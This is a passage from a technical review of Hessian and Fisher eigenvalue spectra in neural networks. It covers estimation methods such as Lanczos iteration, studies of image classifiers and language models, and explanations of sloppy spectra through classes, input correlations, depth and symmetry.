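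If the step size ε is too large, the curvature changes over the step. If ε is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal, and dividing their difference by 2ε magnifies the rounding errors. Granziol and Juarev varied ε on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. A few large eigenvalues were well separated from the rest when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and 0.01 they were no longer separate, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, a single-author preprint (Calvo, 2026), reports a worse failure, in which finite differences made half of the measured curvatures spuriously negative. Calvo used exact products instead.

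### Lanczos iteration

Multiplying a vector by H repeatedly stretches it most along the stiff directions. Lanczos iteration uses this to approximate the eigenvalues of H. It takes a unit vector as the first axis, multiplies it by H, subtracts the part that lies along the first axis, and rescales the rest to unit length to get a second axis at right angles to the first. Each further step does the same with the newest axis, subtracting the parts that lie along all the axes so far. After m steps, H restricted to the m axes is a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate those of H. The approximation is best for the largest and the most negative eigenvalues.

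Stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses the same steps to estimate the whole distribution of eigenvalues. The starting vector is random, so on average its squared length is divided equally among the eigendirections. Each Ritz value has a weight, the squared first component of its eigenvector in the small matrix, and the weights add up to 1. A weight of 0.01 means that roughly 1% of the eigenvalues of H lie near that Ritz value. One step gives only an estimate of the average eigenvalue, but with more steps the method can distinguish more groups of eigenvalues.

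As a rule of thumb, m steps of the method can resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026, *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*). Ten steps therefore reach down to about a hundredth of λ₁, and 1,200 steps to less than a millionth. Large negative eigenvalues in effect halve m, because the iteration has to resolve both ends of the spectrum before the middle. Ten steps then reach only a twenty-fifth of λ₁.

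Running more steps also takes more computing resources because rounding errors have to be corrected. These errors gradually make the axes less perpendicular, and the iteration finds the same eigenvalues again as "ghosts". Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy after about 100 steps at every numerical precision they tried. They solved this by storing all 1,200 axes and repeatedly correcting each new one to keep it perpendicular to the rest, which took about 750 gigabytes of memory across 16 processors.

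Even then, many eigenvalues are too close to zero for the method to determine their sign. For this reason, *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) allows for a "dead-band" around zero when it uses the method to estimate what share of a network's curvature is negative.

### Low-rank Fisher estimates

Another approach avoids iteration. For a classifier, the Fisher matrix is an average, over inputs and classes, of the outer product of each log-probability's gradient with itself. Each class is weighted by the probability the network assigns to it. With n inputs and C classes, there are nC gradients. Their dot products, suitably weighted, form an nC × nC matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as the estimated Fisher matrix. This matrix can be small enough to diagonalize directly.

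The method can produce at most n(C − 1) nonzero eigenvalues. Each of the n inputs contributes C gradients, but these add up to zero when weighted by their probabilities, so at most C − 1 of them are independent. The method estimates the curvature in every other direction as exactly zero, whatever the true value. It also cannot detect negative curvature, since the Fisher matrix has none.

Errors in the smallest eigenvalues matter for some conclusions drawn from sloppiness. *Optimization principles, revisited* (Bialek, 2026) gives a formula relating the amount of random variation in a system's parameters to the average loss of performance it causes. For a fixed amount of variation, this loss of performance is proportional to the geometric mean of the eigenvalues. If half of the eigenvalues are ten times smaller than estimated, the estimated geometric mean is too high by a factor of about three,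 even if the estimates for the stiff directions are perfect.

### Bulk and outliers

Researchers first looked at these spectra in networks small enough for exact calculation. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), Sagun, Bottou and LeCun trained networks with two hidden layers on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. A network with ten units in each hidden layer had 8,070 parameters. After training, nearly all the eigenvalues lay in a bulk around zero, with a few large positive outliers. Adding hidden units added eigenvalues to the bulk but barely changed the outliers.

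They then simplified the data to two clusters of points in a plane and trained networks with 18 to 434 parameters to separate them. The spectrum had two outliers, and as before, enlarging the network only added to the bulk. When the clusters overlapped more, the two outliers were considerably larger. They concluded that the size of the bulk depends on the architecture and the outliers depend on the data. Training with squared error instead of cross-entropy also gave a bulk and outliers.

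Calculating the spectrum exactly soon became impossible as networks grew. Meterez and colleagues credit the first uses of an approximate method, stochastic Lanczos quadrature, on neural networks to Vardan Papyan and to Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues, who studied image classifiers in 2018 and 2019. Several of these papers found about as many outlier eigenvalues as there were classes.

A sloppy spectrum has no gap between a few important directions and all the others, so these results look like evidence against the analogy. But they don't show how the eigenvalues are distributed within the bulk. On a linear axis scaled to fit the outliers, eigenvalues of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁹ fall in the same histogram bar at zero, so a bulk that looks like a single spike could still be spread evenly over many orders of magnitude.

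### A ResNet-20 with true and shuffled labels

Bauer and colleagues examined the bulk on a logarithmic scale. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier with twenty layers and about 270,000 parameters, until it correctly classified every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At several stages of training, they made a low-rank Fisher estimate from 1,500 images.

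About ten eigenvalues were large, one for each class, as in earlier work. The rest formed a continuous tail below them. During training, moderate eigenvalues became rarer and small ones more common, until the density of the tail was close to 1/λ. This density puts equal numbers of eigenvalues between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and so on, which is the definition of a sloppy spectrum.

The untrained network did not have this tail, so the architecture alone cannot account for it. To test the role of the data, the group shuffled the labels so that they were unrelated to the images. The network could still fit all the labels by memorizing each image, but its spectrum shifted the other way during training, with moderate and large eigenvalues becoming more common and the very smallest becoming rarer. Both runs used the same number of parameters and reached zero training loss, so the difference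 must come from the relation between images and labels, though how this relation shapes the spectrum is still unexplained.

The estimate covers at most 5% of the directions in parameter space, because 1,500 images and ten classes can give at most 13,500 nonzero eigenvalues. Bauer and colleagues report that the distribution settled quickly as they added images, especially in the tail. This is good evidence that the shape is not an artifact of the sample, but the estimate does not measure the curvature along the remaining 95% of directions.

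A simpler network in the same paper shows why it helps to distinguish redundancy from sloppiness. It has 100 linear units with 10,000 connections between them, and its task is to turn an input signal into a given output signal. Only about 100 eigenvalues are clearly above zero. The other roughly 9,900 directions are redundant, because changes along them only reshuffle the network's internal patterns of activity, and the output weights can compensate for that. The 100 or so larger eigenvalues still spread almost evenly over about five orders of magnitude, so the network is sloppy even without the redundant directions.

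### Could growing confidence explain the tail?

There is a more mundane reason why curvature might fall during training. Take a classifier with two classes, and let z be its output, the logarithm of the odds it gives to the right answer. The probability of the right answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is p(1 − p). The Gauss–Newton matrix is therefore

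G = average of p(1 − p) ∇z∇zᵀ.

The formulas in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contain the same factor, p(1 − p), for any number of classes. It equals 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. If the network's confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.999 on every example, all the eigenvalues of G fall by a factor of about 90, even if the outputs respond to the parameters exactly as before. A histogram would show moderate eigenvalues becoming small.

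A uniform rise in confidence only shifts the spectrum along the logarithmic axis, but confidence that varies across examples can also change its shape. For large z, the factor p(1 − p) is close to e^(−z). Suppose that z is spread evenly between 3 and 14 across the training examples. The factors then run from about 0.05 to below 10⁻⁶ and are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the gradients ∇z for different examples were orthogonal and had the same length, the eigenvalues of G would be proportional to these factors, and their density would be almost exactly proportional to 1/λ. Real gradients overlap a great deal, so this is a toy case, but it produces a sloppy tail without any of the trade-offs between parameters that make biochemical models sloppy.

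The run with shuffled labels is a natural control. That network also reached zero loss, so it became confident on its training images, yet its eigenvalues grew. If the 1,500 images came from the training set, rising confidence cannot be the whole explanation. However, Bauer and colleagues note that the images need not come from the training set. On new images, the predictions of a network that has memorized random labels may well remain uncertain. That would keep p(1 − p) large, and confidence could then explain part of the contrast.

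Their definition of the Fisher matrix weights each class by its predicted probability, but their formula for the sampled version omits the weight. This is probably a slip in the text. If the computation omitted the weight too, the factor for two classes would be p² + (1 − p)², which approaches 1 as confidence grows, and the explanation based on confidence would fail. But the computed matrix would then not be an estimate of the Fisher matrix.

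The ResNet-20 result is solid evidence that the spectrum depends on the task, but weaker evidence about why. Computing the same network's spectrum with the factor p(1 − p) removed would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

### Language models

The largest model with a published Hessian spectrum appears to be OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model. Its large negative eigenvalues warrant caution because its training data are unknown and the measurement was coarse. Granziol and Juarev ran ten Lanczos steps, without correcting the axes for rounding errors, on 64-token passages from Wikipedia (tokens are words or pieces of words). This gave them at most ten Ritz values to represent 120 billion eigenvalues.

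Ritz values never fall outside the range of the true eigenvalues, so if the Hessian-vector products were accurate, ten steps are enough to show that the model has at least one eigenvalue as negative as the lowest Ritz value. But the products came from finite differences, which gave Calvo many false negative curvatures. Ten steps also cannot determine how many negative eigenvalues there are or what the bulk of the spectrum looks like. Granziol and Juarev suggest that the negative curvature shows the model has not memorized the text and may help explain why models make up facts, but the measurement is too coarse to support those conclusions.

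Their checks on Pythia models are more informative about the method. The training data for these models, a text collection called the Pile, is public, so the researchers could measure the same loss that training reduced. They used passages of up to 2,048 tokens and corrected every axis. For Pythia-160M, the spectrum barely changed when they used 30 times as much text or stored the axes in a 16-bit number format. For Pythia-1.4B, the spectrum was similar for all values of ε from 0.0001 to 0.001. They infer that curvature becomes more stable as models grow, but two models are weak evidence for a trend.

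Meterez and colleagues used a smaller model so that they could measure the spectrum in finer detail. They trained a model with 168 million parameters on 3 billion tokens of web text and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps at several points during training, with 10 million tokens for each Hessian-vector product. When they tested the procedure on artificial spectra whose true shape they knew, it recovered them closely. Their measurements give the most detailed picture of a language model's spectrum so far.

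The spectrum often has two parts, which Meterez and colleagues call the head and the tail. The head contains about as many eigenvalues as there are tokens in the vocabulary (8,192 in this model). Its eigendirections lie mostly in the unembedding layer, the last layer, which scores each possible next token. A language model is in effect a classifier whose classes are tokens, so the head seems to correspond to the ten outliers in ResNet-20. The split is clear in models trained on batches of 1 or 64 sequences but disappears with batches of 1,024. Meterez and colleagues attribute the disappearance to Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its gradients have been. With large batches, they argue, this division cancels the extra curvature of the unembedding layer.

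In a small language model, the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix are nearly the same without Adam's rescaling. The smaller eigenvalues differ more. Earlier evidence that one matrix can substitute for the other came from small classifiers, and this result extends it to the stiff directions of a language model.

Cai and colleagues found that, after warm-up, negative curvature was small compared with the largest positive curvature. But in similar coordinates, which account for Adam's rescaling, Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the positive ones with batches of 64, and much larger with batches of 1,024. Nearly all of the negative curvature was in one type of layer. The suspected cause is units that rarely activate. Their gradients are almost always zero, so Adam divides by a tiny number and makes the curvature along their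 parameters look enormous. If so, the extreme values reflect Adam's rescaling more than the loss, and the optimizer's settings might explain the disagreement.

### Power laws and sloppy spectra

Several groups describe the tail of a network's spectrum as a power law, with the density of eigenvalues proportional to λ^(−β) for some exponent β. If β is greater than 1, the number of eigenvalues above a given λ is proportional to λ^(1−β), so the kth largest eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−s), with s = 1/(β − 1). If β is 2, s is 1, and the hundredth eigenvalue is a hundredth of the first. A sloppy spectrum has β = 1, and the formula for s does not apply because the kth eigenvalue falls exponentially with k, faster than any power.

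Sloppy and power-law spectra can both cover many factors of ten without a gap, but a power-law spectrum has most of its eigenvalues near the bottom of the range. Suppose that 1,000 eigenvalues lie between 0.001 and 1. In a sloppy spectrum, about 333 lie in each factor of ten. In a power law with s = 1, about 900 lie between 0.001 and 0.01, 90 between 0.01 and 0.1, and 10 above that.

Early fits in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) gave β close to 2 and s close to 1. They used only about the top 1,000 eigenvalues, because estimates near zero were too inaccurate. The power law fit less well when labels were noisy. In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (2025), Tang, Gu and colleagues report power laws in language models as well as image classifiers. They also found that the power-law structure predicts how well a language model generalizes during training,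 whereas conventional sharpness measures are nearly useless for this. This predictor could be useful even if the power law holds only for the stiffer directions.

Meterez and colleagues measured much further into the tail, roughly from the 100,000th eigenvalue to the 10 millionth. In this range, s was about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix (β ≈ 2.0) and 0.65 for the Hessian (β ≈ 2.5). The shape of the spectrum was nearly the same for every batch size, with or without Adam's rescaling. By this measure the language model is not sloppy in the strict sense, because each tenfold range of eigenvalues contains many more of them than the range above it.

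This conflicts with the value of β near 1 that Bauer and colleagues found in ResNet-20. The two studies used different methods on different kinds of model and covered different parts of the spectrum, and nobody has yet applied both methods to the same network. Both studies left out most of the spectrum. The language model estimate reached the 10 millionth eigenvalue, which leaves 94% of the model's directions below it, and the ResNet-20 estimate left out 95%.

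Fitted exponents also deserve some scepticism, because many curves look straight on a logarithmic plot over a limited range. Calvo compared several formulas for the singular values of each layer's gradient, a related quantity, and found that a log-normal curve fitted better than a power law for most layers.

### Does each layer have its own curvature?

A spectrum lists the eigenvalues but doesn't show which parameters each eigendirection involves. Many practical methods assume that H is nearly block-diagonal, meaning that the entries linking parameters in different groups are small enough to ignore. Under this assumption, each eigendirection stays within one group, and the methods can treat each group separately.

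Dong and colleagues offer a theory of why this might hold. In a linear classifier with C classes, each class has its own vector of weights. For cross-entropy, the block of H for class i is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xxᵀ, where x is the input and pᵢ is the probability of class i. The block linking classes i and j is minus the average of pᵢpⱼxxᵀ. Before training, every probability is about 1/C, so a linking block is smaller than a diagonal one by a factor of C − 1. This factor is 1 with two classes, 99 with 100 classes, and about 50,000 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. They prove similar results for networks with one hidden layer at random initialization, where each hidden unit also forms a block.

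This corrects an explanation Ronan Collobert gave in 2004. He had observed the block structure in small networks and attributed it to cross-entropy, arguing that training drives p(1 − p) to zero and the linking blocks with it. Dong and colleagues point out that for two classes the same factor multiplies the diagonal blocks, so it cannot shrink the linking blocks relative to them.

Small linking blocks can still matter, because there are many of them. For example, adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the scores for a given input equally, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. The full Hessian has zero curvature in this direction because the linking blocks together exactly cancel the diagonal ones. A block-diagonal approximation drops the linking blocks, so it can make this flat direction look fairly stiff, however many classes there are.

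Granziol and Juarev tested a coarser division, in which each block is a whole layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. They used Qwen-0.6B, which has 28 such layers. For a random probe vector v, the part of Hv in layer b is

(Hv)_b = H_bb v_b + the sum of H_bc v_c over all other layers c.

They compared this sum with its first term alone. If H were block-diagonal, the relative error would be 0 and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors would be 1. They measured an average relative error of 0.94 and an average cosine of 0.31, and concluded that the block-diagonal approximation fails badly.

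A random probe v has about 1/28 of its squared length in each layer, so the other 27 layers also contribute to (Hv)_b. If many eigendirections are involved, these contributions point in unrelated directions, and the squared cosine is roughly the share of (Hv)_b's squared length that comes from the layer itself. If all blocks of H were equally strong, this share would be 1/28, which gives a cosine of 0.19 and an error of 0.98. The measured cosine of 0.31 corresponds to a share of about 10%, which means that entries within a layer are typically about 1.7 times as large as entries linking two layers. Qwen-0.6B therefore has some block structure, but it is weak, and the 27 blocks linking a layer to the others together contribute more to (Hv)_b than the layer's own block does.

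The same test on a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters gave an error of 1.21 and an average cosine near zero. If the products are accurate and the layers' contributions are unrelated, the squares of the error and the cosine should add up to about 1. They add up to 0.98 for Qwen-0.6B but 1.47 for the coding model. Either the contributions from other layers systematically oppose the layer's own, or numerical noise is larger than the signal. Noise seems more likely, because the products were more than twenty times smaller than for Qwen-0.6B. The probe for a single layer also moves the parameters only about a fifth as far as the full probe, so rounding errors affect it more.

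The theorems of Dong and colleagues concern blocks within a layer, one for each hidden unit or class, in small untrained networks, so the Qwen result does not contradict them. But it fits poorly with one of their experiments, in which the Hessian terms linking the two layers of a small network shrank during training with cross-entropy. Results from a network with one hidden layer may not carry over to a transformer with 28 layers.

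A random probe is also less sensitive to sloppy directions. On average, each eigendirection contributes to the squared length of Hv in proportion to the square of its eigenvalue, so a direction with a hundredth of another's curvature contributes a ten-thousandth as much. The test on Qwen-0.6B therefore mainly measures coupling among the stiffer directions, and the sloppy ones could each be confined to a single layer without noticeably affecting the result.

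Meterez and colleagues found some evidence that the eigendirections in the tail of their model's spectrum spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in each. But that deep in the spectrum, each vector that Lanczos iteration returns is a blend of many true eigendirections, so the vectors would look just as evenly spread if each true eigendirection lay within a single layer.

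## What produces the spread in neural networks

The Hessian spectrum of a trained network has many eigenvalues at or near zero, a long tail above them, and a few outliers at the top. Researchers have traced these features to a shortage of data, the class structure of the data, correlations in the inputs, the multiplication of layers, and hidden symmetries. These explanations are compatible, because most account for only one part of the spectrum.

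### More parameters than data

In a network with a single output, the Gauss–Newton matrix G is an average of one term per training example, where each term is the outer product of the output's gradient with itself. Each term has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the average over n examples has at most n. A network with P parameters therefore has at least P − n directions in which G has no curvature. These directions are perpendicular to the output's gradient on every training example, so a small step along them leaves the training predictions unchanged to first order.

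In a classifier with C classes, each example contributes up to C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. Bauer and colleagues expect true zero eigenvalues in networks with more parameters than examples, but the possible number of nonzero eigenvalues also depends on the number of outputs. ResNet-20 has 270,000 parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With ten classes, those images can contribute up to 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so the bound does not guarantee any zeros. The bound is even less useful for the language model that Meterez and colleagues measured. With 10 million tokens and a vocabulary of 8,192, it allows about 82 billion nonzero eigenvalues in a model with 168 million parameters.

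Arjevani points out that the mass of eigenvalues near zero persists when examples far outnumber parameters, and even in the expected loss, the average over the whole data distribution, where a bound based on sample size no longer applies. One of Arjevani's tasks shows why. A network must output the sum of the positive parts of d independent random inputs. It has two hidden layers of d ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. In one family of perfect solutions, each first-layer unit passes on the positive part of a different input, the second layer mixes these values with positive weights, and the output adds up the results. Each positive part then reaches the output multiplied by the sum of the second-layer weights leading out of its unit, so the network solves the task whenever all d sums equal 1.

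The d² weights of the second layer therefore matter only through d sums, which leaves d² − d flat directions however much data there is. For d = 10, that is 90 flat directions among 100 weights. Across all layers, Arjevani finds at least 120 zero eigenvalues for 231 parameters. Some of this flatness depends on the exact form of ReLU. Arjevani also finds d² − d flat directions at typical points away from the minima, as long as the second layer's weights and biases are positive. These directions are no longer exactly flat if GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, replaces it.

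The rank bound is a theorem, and it correctly predicts zero eigenvalues when data are scarce. But it only limits how many eigenvalues can be nonzero. The nonzero eigenvalues could all be equal, so the bound cannot explain the tail or the outliers.

### Classes

The class-based explanation starts from the scores, or logits, that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. Let z_k be the logit of class k and p_k its probability. For cross-entropy,

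G = average of Σ m_kl ∇z_k∇z_lᵀ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes, m_kk = p_k(1 − p_k), and m_kl = −p_k p_l for two different classes.

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, measured how these gradients line up. In fully connected and convolutional networks, both before and after training, the gradients of one logit on different images pointed in similar directions. The gradients of different logits were nearly at right angles. Each gradient ∇z_k is therefore roughly a common vector c_k plus a remainder specific to the image. If the remainders behave like independent noise,

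G ≈ Σ M_kl c_k c_lᵀ + a noise matrix,

where M_kl is the average of m_kl. Raising all the logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so each row of M adds up to zero and the sum has at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. If these are large compared with the noise, they stand apart as outliers. If the noise grows past a threshold, its bulk swallows them, an abrupt change that random matrix theorists call the BBP transition.

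Fort and Ganguli simulated this with 10 classes, 1,000 parameters and 300 examples. They set the noise so that two gradients of the same logit had an average cosine of 0.67, as in real networks, and obtained a bulk and nine outliers. The sum in the formula has at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues whatever the lengths of the common vectors, which contradicts their suggestion that unequal lengths would give ten outliers.

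The clustering of gradients is an assumption of the model. Part of it follows from the structure of the last layer, where each logit has its own weights, so the gradients of different logits are at right angles. The gradient of a logit with respect to its own weights is the vector of features that enter the layer. If the features come from ReLU units, they are never negative, so the vectors for different images tend to point in similar directions. This fits the finding that gradients cluster before training, whatever the class of the image.

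Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, refines the account by grouping gradients by the true class of the example and each other class the network might assign to it. For C classes, this gives one isolated top eigenvalue, C − 1 somewhat smaller ones, and C(C − 1) smaller still, which may merge into a "mini-bulk". With ten classes, the groups contain 1, 9 and 90 eigenvalues, so the classes can account for about the first hundred.

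The tail is much longer than that. In the class-mean model it has to come from the noise, but the Marchenko–Pastur law, which random matrix theory gives for pure noise, is fairly compact. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a generalized form of this law describes the bulk throughout gradient descent in a theoretical model, even though training makes the weights depend on the data. The noise can spread over many powers of ten only if its contributions are weighted very differently. The uneven confidence discussed in the previous section could produce this weighting.

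The classes also affect how large the outliers are. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) derives this for linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinearity in between. The simplest case is a chain of L equal weights w, whose output is wᴸx. The derivative with respect to each weight is wᴸ⁻¹x, so moving all the weights together gives a curvature of Lw²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ if x has unit variance. In terms of the chain's overall strength s = wᴸ, this is L s²⁻²ᐟᴸ.

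Now suppose that the network has many inputs, which are whitened, meaning that a linear transformation has made them uncorrelated with equal variance. Let the targets be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let the network fit them exactly with squared error and balanced layers. The square of the strength with which the network must drive each class output is then the share of examples in that class. If α_max is the largest share, the sharpness is

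L α_max¹⁻¹ᐟᴸ.

For four layers and ten equal classes, the formula gives a sharpness of 0.71, and if one class has half of the examples, it gives 2.4. In experiments, this dependence on class shares held with ordinary random initialization and, approximately, with a tanh nonlinearity. With raw inputs, sharpness no longer varied consistently with the largest share, so correlations among the inputs can easily hide the effect of the labels that the formula describes.

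### Correlations in the input data

The influence of inputs is clearest in linear regression. The output is f = w·x, its gradient with respect to w is x, and its second derivative is zero. For half the average squared error,

H = average of xxᵀ,

which is the correlation matrix of the inputs. It does not depend on the weights or on the targets. Consider two neighbouring pixels with unit variance and a correlation of 0.99. The eigenvalues are 1.99 for raising both weights together and 0.01 for raising one while lowering the other. The data determine the difference between the weights poorly because images rarely show the pixels doing different things.

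Mao and colleagues computed correlation matrices for pixels from CIFAR-10, spectrograms of bird sounds, and sequences of 16 tokens from Wikipedia. The eigenvalues of all three matrices were spread nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale over a very large range. The text result is weaker evidence about raw data because the text features came from the last hidden layer of BERT, a trained network.

Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022) argue in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?* that deep networks inherit this spread. They measured a ten-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and found similar sloppy spectra in the correlation matrix of the inputs, the correlations of activations in each layer, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian. Mao (2025) gives the full argument in *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, including a theorem that bounds the traces of the Fisher and Gauss–Newton matrices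 by the trace of the input correlation matrix, times factors that depend on the weights. A trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so the bound limits the total curvature but doesn't determine how evenly it is spread.

Sloppy activations make each layer's own block of the curvature matrix sloppy. Let h be the activations that enter a layer, and g the derivative of one logit with respect to the layer's outputs. If the layer's weight matrix changes by D, the logit changes by gᵀDh. The curvature along D is the average of (gᵀDh)², which is at most the largest |g|² times the average of |Dh|². If the activations hardly vary in some direction, any D that acts only on that direction has low curvature.

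The proof treats one layer at a time, although the cross-layer test on Qwen-0.6B showed that links between layers matter a great deal. It also assumes sloppy activations, which Mao could derive from sloppy inputs only in special cases, such as certain kernel methods. Finally, it gives only an upper limit on the small eigenvalues, so they could also be small for other reasons.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that varied the inputs. Yang and colleagues generated 50,000 random training examples, each with 200 input values. They made the eigenvalues of the inputs' correlation matrix fall exponentially, either so slowly that the largest was 1.2 times the smallest or so quickly that it was about 400 million times the smallest. The sum of the eigenvalues was about the same in both cases. A randomly initialized network with ten output classes labelled the examples, and other small networks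 learned to reproduce its labels. With the sloppy inputs, whose eigenvalues fell quickly, the eigenvalues of the Hessian and Fisher matrix fell by about three orders of magnitude. With the other inputs, the spectrum dropped sharply after roughly the first hundred eigenvalues and was then flat.

Papyan's count for ten classes is also one hundred. Yang and colleagues do not make this connection, but it suggests that the classes produce the large eigenvalues and the inputs spread out the rest. An early experiment on handwritten digits by Sagun, Bottou and LeCun also suggests that the inputs affect the spectrum. When they replaced the images with random patterns, the spectrum changed considerably, both before and after training.

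However, changing the inputs in this way also changes the task. If a few input directions carry most of the variance, the labels that a random network assigns depend mainly on those directions. The experiment therefore shows that some property of the data controls the tail, but not that correlations alone do. The ResNet-20 runs with true and shuffled labels used the same images but produced different tails, so the labels must also affect the tail.

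### Products of layers

Both the inputs and the labels affect the product structure of a layer's curvature. The gradient of the loss on one example is the outer product of the activations h and the backpropagated error g, where g here means the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. If h and g vary roughly independently across examples, the layer's block of G is approximately the Kronecker product of their correlation matrices. The eigenvalues of this Kronecker product are all the products of one eigenvalue from each matrix.

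Suppose that both matrices have eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The nine pairwise products of these eigenvalues are 1, 0.1 (twice), 0.01 (three times), 0.001 (twice) and 0.0001. Each matrix's eigenvalues span a factor of 100, but the products span a factor of 10,000, and most of them lie in the middle of that range. Multiplication can therefore turn two moderate spreads into a wide one, though it does not by itself put equal numbers of eigenvalues in each factor of ten.

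Calvo uses this structure to break down the exponent s of power-law spectra, in which the kth curvature is proportional to k^(−s). A layer's gradient, averaged over a batch, is a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure its strength along a series of directions. If σ_k is proportional to k^(−γ), and the curvature along the kth direction is proportional to σ_k^α, then substitution gives

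s = αγ.

Calvo measured α in several networks. It was close to 2 in convolutional layers, and in a six-layer GPT-2 it averaged 1.3 in attention layers and 1.0 in the other hidden layers. Across 93 layers, the product αγ matched the measured s with a median error of about 2%.

This accuracy is less impressive than it looks because, as Calvo acknowledges, the identity is algebraic. If the logarithm of curvature is nearly a straight line against log σ_k, its slope against log k must be close to α times the slope of log σ_k, up to sign. The curvatures are also measured along the gradient's directions, typically the top 20 in each layer, and are not eigenvalues of the Hessian. The formula therefore relates the slopes of three plots, and whatever sets α and γ must cause the spread. Switching the GPT-2 model from predicting tokens to two-way classification raised α towards 2, so the exponent depends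 on the task as well as on the type of layer.

Depth can separate eigenvalues even when the data are balanced. For example, suppose a linear network has two uncorrelated inputs of unit variance. Its first layer computes ax₁ + bx₂, and L − 1 further weights multiply the result. If b is zero and all the other weights are 1, the output is x₁. Raising a or any of the later weights by the same amount has the same effect on the output, so these L weights share one eigendirection with eigenvalue L. The second input can enter only through b, whose direction has eigenvalue 1. The remaining L − 1 eigenvalues are zero.

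*Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear networks with whitened inputs and equally strong targets. The nonzero eigenvalues form two clusters, one about L times as large as the other, where L is the number of layers. Simulations with two to seven layers closely matched the prediction. Deng and colleagues conclude that unbalanced data are sufficient but not necessary for a split spectrum.

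The small example also contradicts a result of Singh and colleagues, who conclude that the number of nonzero eigenvalues in a linear network with balanced layers is at most the square of its narrowest width. They connect this limit to the many eigenvalues near zero in real networks. The example satisfies their assumptions and has a narrowest width of 1, but it has two nonzero eigenvalues, L and 1. Their count omits directions that would make the network respond to an input it currently ignores. With 784 whitened inputs, ten outputs and no hidden layer narrower than ten, the correct count is 7,840, while their formula gives 100.

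A factor of L is small next to the many orders of magnitude in measured spectra. Depth has a larger effect when the network carries signals of different strengths. A direction that connects a new input to a signal of strength s has curvature s²⁻²ᐟᴸ. If one signal is 100 times as strong as another, the ratio of these curvatures is 1 with one layer, 100 with two, and about 4,000 with ten. The targets help determine the Hessian in a deeper network because they affect how strong each signal becomes, whereas in linear regression they have no effect on it.

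### Broken symmetry

Arjevani looks for a different cause, one that would explain why eigenvalues cluster even in very small networks. The idea rests on symmetry, which can make eigenvalues repeat. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.2 everywhere else stays the same when its rows and columns are reordered in the same way. The direction (1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1.4, and every direction whose entries add up to zero has eigenvalue 0.8. Those directions fill a plane, so 0.8 occurs twice. In a k × k matrix of this form, the repeated eigenvalue occurs k − 1 times. If the diagonal changes slightly, to 1, 1.05 and 0.95, the double eigenvalue splits into about 0.83 and 0.77.

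On this account, the outliers of a trained network come from a repeated eigenvalue that has split. Arjevani demonstrates this on data with k classes, each a round cloud of points about a randomly placed centre. Moving the centres to the nearest arrangement in which they are orthogonal unit vectors makes the classes interchangeable, and the Hessian of a three-layer ReLU network then has an eigenvalue that occurs k − 1 times. Moving the centres back splits this eigenvalue into k − 1 outliers. In the symmetric arrangement, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero as k grows, because the other directions are flat or only weakly aligned with the data.

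The symmetry is easy to miss because the weights need not have it. In one example, two clouds of points are centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so swapping the two input coordinates leaves the data distribution unchanged. At the solutions Arjevani studies, each first-layer unit gives both inputs the same weight. Swapping the two columns of a small change to the first-layer weights therefore leaves the curvature along that change the same, even if the second-layer weights have no symmetry. Together with similar swaps, this forces the nonzero eigenvalues into pairs. The network has 17 parameters, and its Hessian has 11 zero eigenvalues and three pairs. Adding one more bias parameter breaks part of the symmetry and splits two of the pairs. The Hessian then has 12 zero eigenvalues, one pair and four single eigenvalues.

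For balanced classes, this account and the class-mean model are closely related. If the classes are interchangeable, the diagonal entries of the matrix M in Fort and Ganguli's formula are all equal, and so are the off-diagonal entries, so M has a repeated eigenvalue too. The accounts differ in regression. In the task of summing positive parts, the network has one output and no classes, yet Arjevani finds that the number of outliers grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The inputs are also uncorrelated, so sloppy data cannot explain these outliers.

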